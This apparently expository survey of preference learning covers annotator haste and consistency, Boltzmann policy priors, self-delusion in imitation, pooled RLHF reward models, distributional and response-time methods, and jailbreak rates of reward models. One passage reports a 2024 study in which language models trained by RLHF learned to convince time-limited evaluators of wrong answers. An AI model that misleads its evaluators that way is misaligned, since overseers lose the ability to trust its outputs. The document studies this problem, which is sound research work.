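We calculated the medians and means from the published estimates. In the last two models, the sensitivities follow lognormal distributions, which allow only positive values and have a long upper tail. The models differ only in whether people who mind time more may also tend to mind cost more. Allowing this halves the mean value of an hour, because the mean depends heavily on a few people in the tail, whose values the survey data barely constrain. The medians differ much less.

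Another common choice, the normal distribution, can imply implausible preferences. One of the normal models that Hess and Rose fitted implies that 35% of travellers would prefer a longer journey (our calculation). They included the normal distribution partly because researchers often use it, but they consider it inappropriate for these data.

### Consistency or taste

Some economists had argued that much of the apparent variation in taste is variation in consistency, which they call scale. They built models with a separate random term for it. Hess and Rose accept that people differ in consistency, but argue that these models can't separate it from taste, just as choices in the cup example couldn't separate beta from L and h.

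They criticise Greene and Hensher's *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (2010), among others, for reading the two parts of such a model as separate measurements. Adding a random consistency term to a model with normally distributed tastes does improve the fit a great deal, raising the log-likelihood by about 300 in the Danish data. But multiplying a normal distribution by a lognormal one also produces a more flexible shape, which could account for some or all of the gain.

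To remove this advantage, Hess and Rose used lognormal distributions throughout, since the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. One model had a random consistency term and independent tastes, while the other had correlated tastes and no separate consistency term. Each model had five parameters, and their log-likelihoods were −9,326.45 and −9,326.70. The models are mathematically equivalent, and the small difference comes from approximating the averages with random draws. We therefore cannot tell from the answers whether some travellers choose more consistently than others or whether travellers who care more about time also tend to care more about money.

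*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) gives an example about buying appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which raises the correlation between the two responses. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers it. Differences in how consistently people choose raise it again. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, a researcher can't tell from the data how much of it comes from each source. At most, the researcher can report that the data don't reject the pattern that differences in consistency alone would produce.

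For many purposes, the dispute doesn't need to be settled. A route planner for one traveller only needs the value of an hour, which is a ratio of two sensitivities, so consistency cancels out. The dispute matters more when a robot has to compromise between people. Suppose one person's estimated sensitivities are all twice another's. That could justify giving their wishes more weight if they care twice as much, but not if they only choose more consistently. Hess and Rose suggest linking consistency to something the researcher can measure, such as a feature of the person or the survey. This helps only if that feature doesn't also affect taste.

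### A mistake that someone repeats

Averaging over the trait per person changes how a learner should interpret repeated mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter with three routes to work who takes route A four days in a row, even though route B is the best. Given the commuter's goal, a standard Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day because it treats each day's choice as independent.

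Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of separate choices:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

J is the total discounted reward a person can expect from following policy π. This formula is a prior over people, with the policy as the hidden trait. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but each person keeps the same policy over time. After a person takes route A for four days, policies that choose A become much more probable, so the model predicts A for the fifth day.

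The same idea should make a learner less confident about goals. Suppose, as our own illustration, that there are only two routes, one is better for the commuter by 2, and the learner wants to know which. If the commuter chooses afresh every morning with beta = 1, four days on route A multiply the odds that A is better by about 3,000. If the commuter chose once by the same rule and then kept taking that route, the odds rise by a factor of only about 7, however many days the learner watches.

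The set of possible policies is enormous, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes the situation and a list of random numbers as input. Each list produces a different policy. They train the network to produce policies that earn a high reward while varying as much as possible. To predict a real person's actions, they draw 50,000 policies from the network, record each one in action, and train a second network to predict the next action from everything that has happened so far. This second network learns to average over policies without computing which ones are likely.

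They tested the method on *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model had to predict each player's next action in games of about three minutes, played by real pairs of people in three kitchens. It needed no human recordings for training, because the reward was known. A standard Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any kitchen. The new model predicted almost as well as one trained on recordings of other people playing in the same kitchens.

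This success arose partly because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing, so a model could score well by predicting "stay" most of the time. For the same reason, an alternative that ignored the reward and averaged over random policies scored almost as well. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed the "stay" actions, that alternative did badly and the standard Boltzmann model improved. Their own model still predicted better than both, though it picked the right action slightly less often than the model trained on human play.

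Here too, the results depended on the prior, which is the researchers' assumption about how consistent people are likely to be in any one situation, before taking reward into account. A prior that favoured consistent people gave better predictions in all three kitchens than one that allowed more randomness.

They also trained robot partners with each model of people, and those trained with the new model cooperated better than those trained with the standard Boltzmann model. Giving the robots a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, although it should have helped them adapt. The researchers suspect that robots with a memory are harder to train. The partner in the test was also a single program trained to imitate many people at once, so there may have been little to adapt to.

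None of these experiments inferred a goal. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known has no chance of finding the reward when it is unknown. This is a good reason to doubt the standard model, but a model that predicts behaviour better won't necessarily infer the reward better, as Shah and colleagues found with learned planners.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

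A network that predicts people by averaging over their types can go wrong when a robot uses it to choose actions. Suppose a robot starts carrying cups for a new owner. Half of all owners are careful and take the detour on 90% of crossings, and the other half are hurried and take it on 10% (the numbers are our illustration). The robot doesn't know which type its owner is, so it imitates the average and picks either route with equal probability. Say it takes the short route.

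That choice would be good evidence of hurry if the owner had made it, but the robot made it, so it is not evidence about the owner. A network trained on recordings of people doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so it now gives a 90% probability that the owner is hurried and takes the short route again 82% of the time. Although the robot has learned nothing about its owner, the probability is 99% after two short crossings.

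*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. An imitator that has seen only the expert's choices opens a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because everyone in its data who opened that box found it there.

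The correction comes from the theory of causation. When a person acts, the learner should update its beliefs about z using both the action a and what followed, o:

$$p(z \mid a, o) \propto p(z)\; p(a \mid z)\; p(o \mid z, a)$$

When the robot acts, its choice didn't depend on the true z, so the middle factor has to go:

$$p(z \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto p(z)\; p(o \mid z, a)$$

The notation do(a) means that something outside the model set the action. The robot can still learn from the action's consequences. Suppose a careful owner complains after half of all short crossings and a hurried owner after a tenth. After one short crossing and a complaint, the correct probability that the owner is careful is 83%. A robot that also counts its own action as evidence arrives at 36%, so it still treats its owner as probably hurried.

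To act on the corrected beliefs, the robot can draw a type at random according to its current probabilities, do what that type would do, and update only on the result. This method is called Thompson sampling. Ortega and colleagues compared it with the faulty version, which treats the imitator's own actions as evidence, on a simulated gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time. The faulty version settled on a wrong arm within twenty pulls in two of its three runs. The corrected version ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three of its runs. Six runs are only a demonstration, but we would expect this result from the equations.

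The error does little harm if a trait is purely a matter of style, because a robot that happens to start in a hurried style and keeps to it behaves like one of the people in its data. The error is harmful when z also determines the outcome, as when z stands for something the demonstrators knew and the robot doesn't, such as what the owner wants or whether the carpet is new.

Removing the middle factor requires a model with an explicit z, and a network trained only to predict the next action doesn't have one. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose training it differently. The network chooses an action, and an expert who knows z shows what they would have done in the same situation. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the game continues from the network's choice. The network can then learn that its earlier choices carry no information about z.

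This requires an expert who is available throughout training. With recordings alone, the method fails as soon as the network's choice differs from the recorded one, because nobody knows what the same person would have done next. Another recording might begin with the network's choice, but it could come from someone with a different z. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions wouldn't help. The designer has to add assumptions about the hidden variable, and Ortega and colleagues wrote that how to do this within such training is an open problem.

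They also expect the error to be negligible when observations reveal most of what the demonstrators knew. For example, a robot that can see the new carpet and the time of the owner's train has little left to infer from its own choice of route.

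## Hidden annotator traits in the comparisons that train language models

Carefulness and haste affect how people judge answers as well as how they carry cups. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model on such judgements, fits a reward model to annotators' comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual procedure pools the comparisons and gives the reward model no information about who made them. The reward model therefore averages over annotators' traits, but this average differs from the deliberate ones in the previous section.

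### What a pooled reward model learns

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, shared by all annotators. If a hurried annotator prefers a short answer and a careful one prefers a long answer to the same question, the same two scores must account for both choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, a lapse of judgement or the instructions the annotator followed. They prove that standard fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative:

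$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here A is the set of possible answers and p(a,b) is the share of comparisons, across all annotators, in which a beats b. An answer compared with itself counts as half a win.

The proof uses the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted win rates against all the alternatives add up to the same total as its observed win rates. Suppose answer a has a higher Borda count than answer b, but the model doesn't score it higher. The model then predicts that a does no better than b against any third answer, and that a wins at most half of its comparisons with b. So a's predicted total can't exceed b's, which contradicts a's higher observed total. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

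If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in their individual rankings, so it largely ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Reading about it would bother them only slightly and could matter enormously to the others, but the reward model gives answers that mention the grant a low score.

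Some carelessness does not harm the ranking. If the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, the learned scores rank the answers by average utility, under a mild condition on the noise. But hasty annotators can also miss a particular kind of fault, such as an invented citation. Their errors then depend on the answer, so this guarantee no longer applies.

The Borda count also depends on how often annotators see each alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of annotator. One type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. It also has the highest Borda count when the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives, but at 4% the first answer has the highest count. Collecting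 more data in the same proportions doesn't fix this.

To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of different groups from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top choice for 136. Most rankings were stable, but the data were survey responses rather than judgements of a chatbot.

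### When most annotators are in a hurry

Suppose 70% of annotators are hurried and prefer answer x by 1, while 30% are careful and prefer answer y by 3 (our illustration). With beta = 1, the share of comparisons that x wins is

$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 = 0.526$$

The reward model scores x 0.10 higher than y. But average utility is 0.2 higher for y, because the careful minority's stronger preference for y contributes 0.9 and the hurried majority's preference for x contributes 0.7.

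How bad this is depends on why the hurried annotators prefer x. Perhaps x is short, y is thorough, and people in a hurry also want short answers when they use the assistant. In that case, their judgement is a matter of taste, and personalisation is the best policy. If we count each person's less preferred answer as zero, then giving each group its favourite is worth 1.6 on average, compared with 0.9 for giving everyone y and 0.7 for giving everyone x.

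Alternatively, x may contain an error that the hurried annotators had no time to find. If they would agree with the careful ones after checking, y is better by 3 for everyone, so the reward model's choice of x is worse than y by an average of 3 instead of 0.2. Personalisation would give the wrong answer to the people least likely to notice the error.

The comparisons are identical in both cases, so someone has to decide which judgements to treat as mistakes. For many real answers this is unclear. For example, an annotator who skims a long answer may miss an error in it and also genuinely dislike its length.

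Even the claim that average utility favours y assumes that all annotators choose equally consistently. The careful annotators may instead care no more about the choice than the hurried ones but choose three times as consistently. In that case they prefer y by only 1, average utility favours x by 0.4, and there is no reversal.

### Judging answers with too little time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested what happens when training relies on people with limited time. Participants judged whether a model's answers were correct before and after RLHF, and the researchers checked these judgements against known correct answers. They concluded from 150 hours of human evaluation that the models had learned to convince people of wrong answers. Earlier research had used reward signals designed to be easy to exploit, but this study found the problem with widely accepted ones.

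This 2024 result comes from models much weaker than today's. The study warns that subtle errors become harder for people to catch as models take on more complex tasks. That is a good reason to expect the problem to persist, though better tools for evaluators could offset it.

Time pressure can lead evaluators to favour a less accurate model. Suppose, as our own illustration, that hurried evaluators approve every correct answer, 25% of obviously wrong answers and 75% of convincing wrong ones. They would approve 70% of the answers from a model that is right 60% of the time and makes only obvious mistakes, but 88% from a model that is right half the time and makes only convincing mistakes. With more time, they might approve only 5% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the convincing ones. The more accurate model would then have the higher approval rate, 62% compared with 55%.

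Annotators' haste is therefore more dangerous when the language model is being trained than when the set of answers is fixed. An occasional convincing mistake may have little effect on the reward model, but training the language model for high scores makes such mistakes more common.

Annotators also disagree for reasons unrelated to effort. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that disagreement often reflects an underspecified task, differences in the style of the answers, or a model's refusal to answer, rather than annotators' errors. So a company shouldn't simply discard annotators who disagree with the majority. In our example, discarding them would remove the careful annotators and raise x's share of the comparisons from 53% to 73%.

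### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context has a large effect on how people judge the answer.

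One test of DPL used a dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward model had no record of which instruction the annotator had followed, so the instruction was hidden context. DPL detected its effect. In the version that models scores with a normal distribution, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

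The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one. In the table, the jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and helpfulness accuracy is how often it agreed with annotators on ordinary prompts. The cautious versions of DPL rank answers by the first percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean.

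| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution helps because harmful answers tend to divide opinion. In our illustration, a harmful answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a safe one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their first percentiles are about −1.5 and −0.2, so the safe answer ranks higher by that measure despite its lower mean.

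Without this caution, both versions of DPL did worse than the standard reward model. The experiment tested only the reward models' preferences, not chatbots trained on them. The hidden context was a choice between two sharply different instructions, which is probably easier to detect than a difference in carefulness. A cautious ranking can also let a minority block an answer, whether they were careful and found a fault or hurried and misread the answer.

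### The limits of anonymous comparisons

If annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average direction of preference. The choices don't show how much of the disagreement would persist if the same people answered again, or how many annotators would have declined to choose.

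*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues (2024). They argue that when groups have systematically different preferences, pairwise comparisons can mix those preferences in ways that no analysis can undo without further structure. They therefore recommend ternary or otherwise richer feedback.

The problem can arise with just three answers, A, B and C (our illustration). In one population, half the people firmly rank them A, B, C and the other half firmly rank them C, B, A. In a second population, everyone chooses at random. Both populations split evenly on every pair of answers, so anonymous comparisons can't distinguish them. But if each person ranks all three answers, the first population produces only two of the six possible orders, while the second produces all six equally often.

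Chidambaram and colleagues also use a form of expectation-maximisation, the method that sorted cup carriers into types, to find groups of annotators and train a policy for each. Shirali and colleagues object that this approach has no guarantees and needs extra assumptions to identify the groups.

A developer who wants one policy for everyone may need to know only the average reward across groups, not the groups themselves, but anonymous comparisons don't determine the average either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always choose the answer they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry.

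Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. They define a method's distortion as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same beta. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

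$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when beta is 5.

Their proof uses a population like this one, though the numbers and motives are ours. About 20% of people are careful and notice that only answer a is correct. They value it at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% don't notice and find the other answers slightly more pleasant to read, so they value a at 0 and the others at 0.1. With beta = 5, each answer wins half of its comparisons against every other answer. Answer a has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but a learner can't tell from the comparisons which answer is a.

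For RLHF, the distortion is at least about beta when beta is large. It is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 when beta is 5, if there is no limit on how far training can move the language model. But developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with beta. This can happen when almost all comparisons involve a popular answer c that the original model rarely produces. The scores of two other answers, a and b, then depend mainly on how often each beats c, and the trained model may have to choose between a and b using scores that barely reflect which is better.

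Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, even when the trained model has to stay close to the original. The method looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted mix, instead of fitting a reward function. But it doesn't help in our example of the hurried majority, where only two answers are available and it chooses x because x wins 52.6% of the time. The distortion bounds also take every preference at face value, so they don't account for utility that people would recognise only after checking an answer.

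Shirali and colleagues study what developers could learn from knowing more about their annotators when using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers can approximately correct DPO if they can link two comparisons by the same annotator. If at least one annotator of every type judges each pair of answers, there is a consistent method, which approaches the best policy for average reward as the data grow.

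That method uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if $d_u$ is the amount by which type u prefers x to y,

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } x)}{P(\text{all choose } y)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u d_u\Big)$$

The sum is the average preference multiplied by the number of types, which is what the learner needs. Suppose a panel has seven hurried and three careful members from our example, each counted as a type. The sum is 7 − 9 = −2, so the panel correctly favours y, agreeing on it about 7.4 times as often as on x. But the panel is unanimous on only about one pair in 10,000, and the method discards the rest.

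Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of annotator, any consistent method of this direct kind must ignore every pair on which the types disagree, so changing the loss function can't recover the discarded data. They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. This uses all the data, but the developer has to know each annotator's type and train the extra models.

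They also tested the unanimous method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on judgements from three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. DPO agreed with the true average reward in 67.4% of test cases with anonymous judgements and 71.7% with unanimous ones. For reward models, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. To build the unanimous dataset, they kept sampling judgements for each pair until all three types agreed. This took more judgements per pair, so the comparison doesn't show which approach would do better with the same number of judgements.

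### Learning more than one reward function

A learner can avoid averaging by giving each user their own reward function. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) builds on one such method, the variational preference learning of Poddar and colleagues (2024). Variational preference learning infers a code from a set of one user's comparisons, much as the method of Yu and colleagues infers one from recordings, and the reward model uses that code to predict the user's choices. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises codes that are far from a standard distribution, which keeps the codes of different users comparable.

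As with recordings, the code can represent haste as part of the goal. If some users approve false answers because they are in a hurry, the model can learn a code for people who like false answers.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' method, Pareto optimal preference learning, learns a set of policies or reward functions without knowing who made each comparison. It looks for Pareto-optimal ones, meaning that no alternative satisfies all the same comparisons and at least one more. The method starts with random candidates and puts the comparisons in random order. It keeps the candidates that satisfy the first comparison, then those that also satisfy the second, and so on, skipping any comparison that would eliminate all the remaining candidates. When one candidate remains, the method saves it and starts again with a new order. It then makes small random changes to the saved candidates and repeats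 the process.

In simulated robot-arm tasks, the researchers created one group that preferred safe, slow movements and another that preferred speed. Over ten runs, their method tended to find better policies for each group, and better compromises between them, than training many policies on the pooled preferences in the usual way. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a conflict between carefulness and haste, but the preferences came from programs, and neither group was making mistakes.

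They also repeated the jailbreak test. Averaging the scores from all the learned reward functions gave a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1% and a jailbreak rate of 17.6%, compared with a jailbreak rate of 25.1% for the standard reward model. Their method resisted jailbreaks better than DPL did without caution. A cautious rule based on the tenth percentile of the scores lowered the jailbreak rate to 15.0%, slightly above the 13.4% of cautious categorical DPL.

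The theorem behind this method, that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, assumes that the comparisons contain no noise. Real annotators make mistakes, and any mistaken comparison may come first in the random order and eliminate every candidate that ranks that pair correctly.

A developer who wants a single policy could instead maximise the reward of the worst-off group, as Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) propose in *MaxMin-RLHF*. This protects minorities, but Shirali and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't determine which policy is best by this standard, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change its choices. Suppose hurried annotators value x at 1 and y at 0, while careful ones value x at 0 and y at 3. The worst-off group gets 0 either way. Adding 5 to both of the hurried group's rewards gives the worst-off group 0 from x and 3 from y,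 so y is better. Adding 5 to the careful group's rewards instead gives the worst-off group 1 from x and 0 from y, so x is better. The developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group, perhaps the value of getting no answer.

The cautious rules in the jailbreak tests are similar in that they focus on low scores, and their results depended heavily on the reward functions they used. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues applied their tenth-percentile rule to a Bayesian method that assumes Boltzmann choices, the jailbreak rate fell only from 28.3% to 27.8%, while helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.5% to 50.4%.

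Lin and Brown instead look for what users have in common. They assume that each user has personal goals but that everyone shares a large penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty outweighs any possible difference in personal rewards, all users prefer safe behaviour to unsafe, and a reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons also ranks safe behaviour higher. But the pooled model also learns the majority's personal goals. With ten possible trajectories, a group that provides more than 90% of the data always determines the ranking (our calculation from their theorem). A smaller share is enough if users disagree only about trajectories that the group ranks far apart.

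To avoid this, they use variational preference learning to train a set of skills that suit different users. For a new task, they train a second policy to choose among these skills, using only the task's reward. This policy should still behave safely because every skill it can choose reflects the shared concern for safety.

They tested this on six simulated control problems. In the table, a reward of 1 equals that of a method given the true safety penalty, and a safety cost of 1 equals that of a method that does not account for safety.

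| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Adds the pooled reward model to the task reward, with equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Chooses among learned skills | 0.93 | 0.03 |

When one group provided ten times as much data as the others, the average results of the skill-based approach changed by less than 0.02. The pooled approach got worse by at least 0.1, averaged over different weights for the two rewards. In a small test with a language task, the skill-based approach chose no harmful answers, but its task reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for a method that ignored safety.

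All these users were simulated and followed the same safety rule. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the judgements at random, safety got worse while task performance hardly changed. Hurried annotators could cause a more serious problem than random flips, because if most of them miss the same hazard, their comparisons no longer show a shared preference for avoiding it, and the learned skills may include that hazard.

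## Measurements that separate traits from goals

A hasty person with a strong preference and a careful person with a weak one can choose the same option equally often. They usually take different amounts of time to decide, so a learner that records decision times can often tell them apart. The learner can also get information that ordinary comparisons lack by repeating questions, letting people decline, or choosing questions that distinguish between competing explanations.

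### How long a decision takes

Psychologists usually model such decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between x and y gathers noisy evidence about which is better. The running total of this evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, with random fluctuations. The rate v represents how strongly the person prefers x, and is negative if they prefer y. The person chooses x when the total reaches a threshold b, and y when it reaches −b.

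The threshold represents caution. A careful person waits for more evidence, while a hurried person answers sooner and picks the worse option more often. If x is better (v is positive), the probability of choosing it is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2bv)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with beta equal to 2b. Choices therefore reveal only the product of caution and preference. The average decision time depends on them differently:

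$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\,\tanh(bv)$$

Here tanh(bv) is the probability of choosing the better option minus the probability of choosing the worse one. Two people can match on the first formula and differ widely on the second (our illustration, in the model's own units of time):

| Person | Threshold b | Preference v | Chooses the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.5 | 0.5 | 82% | 1.91 |
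| Hasty | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.21 |

With enough answers from one person, a learner can work out both quantities. The choices give bv, which is 0.75 for both people. Dividing tanh(bv) by the average time gives v/b, which is 0.33 for the careful person and 3 for the hasty one. Multiplying bv by v/b and taking the square root gives v, so the learner correctly finds preferences of 0.5 and 1.5. The learner needs both bv and v/b, because choices alone make the two preferences look equal, and v/b alone makes the hasty person's preference look nine times as strong instead of three.

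These formulas also assume that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. Suppose an expert and a novice have the same preference and the same threshold, but the expert's evidence fluctuates half as much. The formulas then give the expert twice the novice's preference and threshold, so the expert seems to care twice as much. Decision times separate caution from preference only because the model fixes the noise level, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can't avoid assumptions of this kind.

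### Preferences too strong for choices to measure

Decision times can help even if everyone has the same goal and the same threshold. When one option is much better, almost everyone picks it, so it is hard to tell from the choices how much better it is. In our illustration with b = 1, raising v from 2 to 4 raises the share choosing the better option from 98.2% to 99.97%, a difference that is hard to detect, but halves the average time from 0.48 to 0.25. Hanslope and Aitchison wanted information about care for a similar reason, but their learner received the care level as an input, whereas any computer can record how long an answer takes.

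*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) builds a reward model on this idea. With b = 1, the difference in reward between two outputs equals the average choice (counting +1 for the first output and −1 for the second) divided by the average time. But a typical dataset contains only one answer for each pair of outputs, so the learner must predict the average time, and any error in that prediction distorts the reward.

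Their method has two stages. The learner first fits a rough reward model r̃ to the choices and trains a second model t to predict the average time for each pair. It then looks for the reward difference r that minimises the average of

$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2$$

where Y is the choice and T the recorded time. Without the middle term, r would be roughly the choice divided by the predicted time. The middle term cancels most of the effect of errors in the first stage, so that small errors in r̃ and t cause much smaller errors in r.

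The researchers tested a version that doesn't need to know the threshold on 2,000 simulated comparisons. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the mean squared error rose from 13.1 to 20.2 for the choice-only method, but only from 9.3 to 10.1 for the new method. Careful annotators are harder to learn from using choices alone because they rarely pick the worse option. The improvement in decisions was smaller. At a threshold of 2.5, the average shortfall from picking the wrong option was 0.376 with choices alone, 0.317 with times but no middle term, and 0.309 with the full method, so most of the improvement came from adding the times.

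When the threshold is unknown, the method recovers the reward divided by the threshold. This ratio is enough to rank outputs if all annotators are equally cautious, but not to compare a careful annotator's preferences with a hasty one's. Sawarni and colleagues also tested the method on a large collection of generated images, again with simulated choices and times. The tests show that the method works if people follow the drift-diffusion model, but not whether people actually follow it.

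### Averages from people who answer once

When annotators want different things, the usual reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, which largely leaves out how strongly people feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use decision times to recover the average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only one question.

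They count each choice as z = +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on how long it took, and average the results:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i\, w_b(t_i)$$

The weight falls steeply with time. For a threshold of 1, an answer gets a weight of about 4 after 0.2 time units, 1 after 0.5, 0.16 after 1, and 0.004 after 2 (our calculation from the researchers' formula). Fast answers get more weight because they tend to come from people with strong preferences. The researchers prove that the expected result is exactly the average of v, however preferences vary, and that no other smooth weighting has this property.

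In the earlier example, 70% of annotators prefer x by 1 and 30% prefer y by 3. Answer x wins 52.6% of comparisons, although y's average utility is 0.2 higher. If everyone has a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to beta = 1, annotators who prefer y take 0.15 time units on average and those who prefer x take 0.23. With enough answers, the weighted average approaches −0.2, which correctly ranks y above x.

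The learner has to estimate the threshold first, and it does so from the fastest answers. Hardly anyone can reach a distant threshold in a very short time, whatever they prefer, so the frequency of very fast answers shows how far away the threshold is. In symbols, for a large number λ,

$$b \approx -\frac{\log\big(\text{average of } e^{-\lambda t}\big)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

Comparing the results for λ and 4λ removes most of the remaining bias. But λ can grow only slowly with the amount of data, and Echenique and colleagues concede that the threshold estimate converges more slowly than the rest of the method.

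In simulations with a threshold of 1.25, their method's error kept falling as they added data. A method that used only choices levelled off at a wrong answer, even though the researchers gave it the true threshold. Both results held for a single pair of options and for rewards with four features, and for every distribution of preferences they tried.

They also estimated how the average participant trades money against delay, using a 2019 dataset in which 98 participants chose between a smaller payment today and a payment of 10 after a delay of between a day and a year. The score was cosine similarity, which is 1 when the estimated trade-off matches the target. With 5,000 anonymous answers, the new method scored about 0.998 and the choice-only method 0.993 to 0.994. As angles, these are errors of just under 4 degrees and about 6.5 degrees (our calculation), so both methods were close to the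 target.

Nobody knows the participants' true preferences, so the researchers fitted a choice-only model to each participant separately and used the average as the test's target. Each fit multiplies a person's preferences by their threshold, so cautious participants count for more in the target. The test still shows that adding response times to anonymous answers brings the estimate closer to what one would learn by studying each person separately.

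### When caution varies

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which rules out differences in carefulness. If thresholds vary, Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the threshold of the least cautious person. This happens because the least cautious people give the fastest answers.

A learner that assumes one threshold for everyone can get the direction of the average preference wrong. In our illustration, half of the annotators are careful, with a threshold of 1.5, and prefer y by 1.5. The other half are hasty, with a threshold of 0.5, and prefer x by 0.5. The average preference is therefore for y, by 0.5. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, gives the careful annotators' slower answers almost no weight, and estimates that the average preference is for x, by about 0.24. Counting votes would have favoured the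 right answer, because y wins 68% of the comparisons.

The error is small if all thresholds lie in a narrow range. Echenique and colleagues also suggest estimating a separate threshold for each group when caution depends on something the dataset records, such as the type of task or the annotation software. This won't help when two annotators use the same software for the same task but one is in more of a hurry to finish.

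A fixed threshold also appears in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026), where a neural network predicts a new person's next choice from a few examples of their choices, without retraining. The paper proves that a simple network of this kind, trained on choices alone, can be wrong about some people no matter how many examples it receives.

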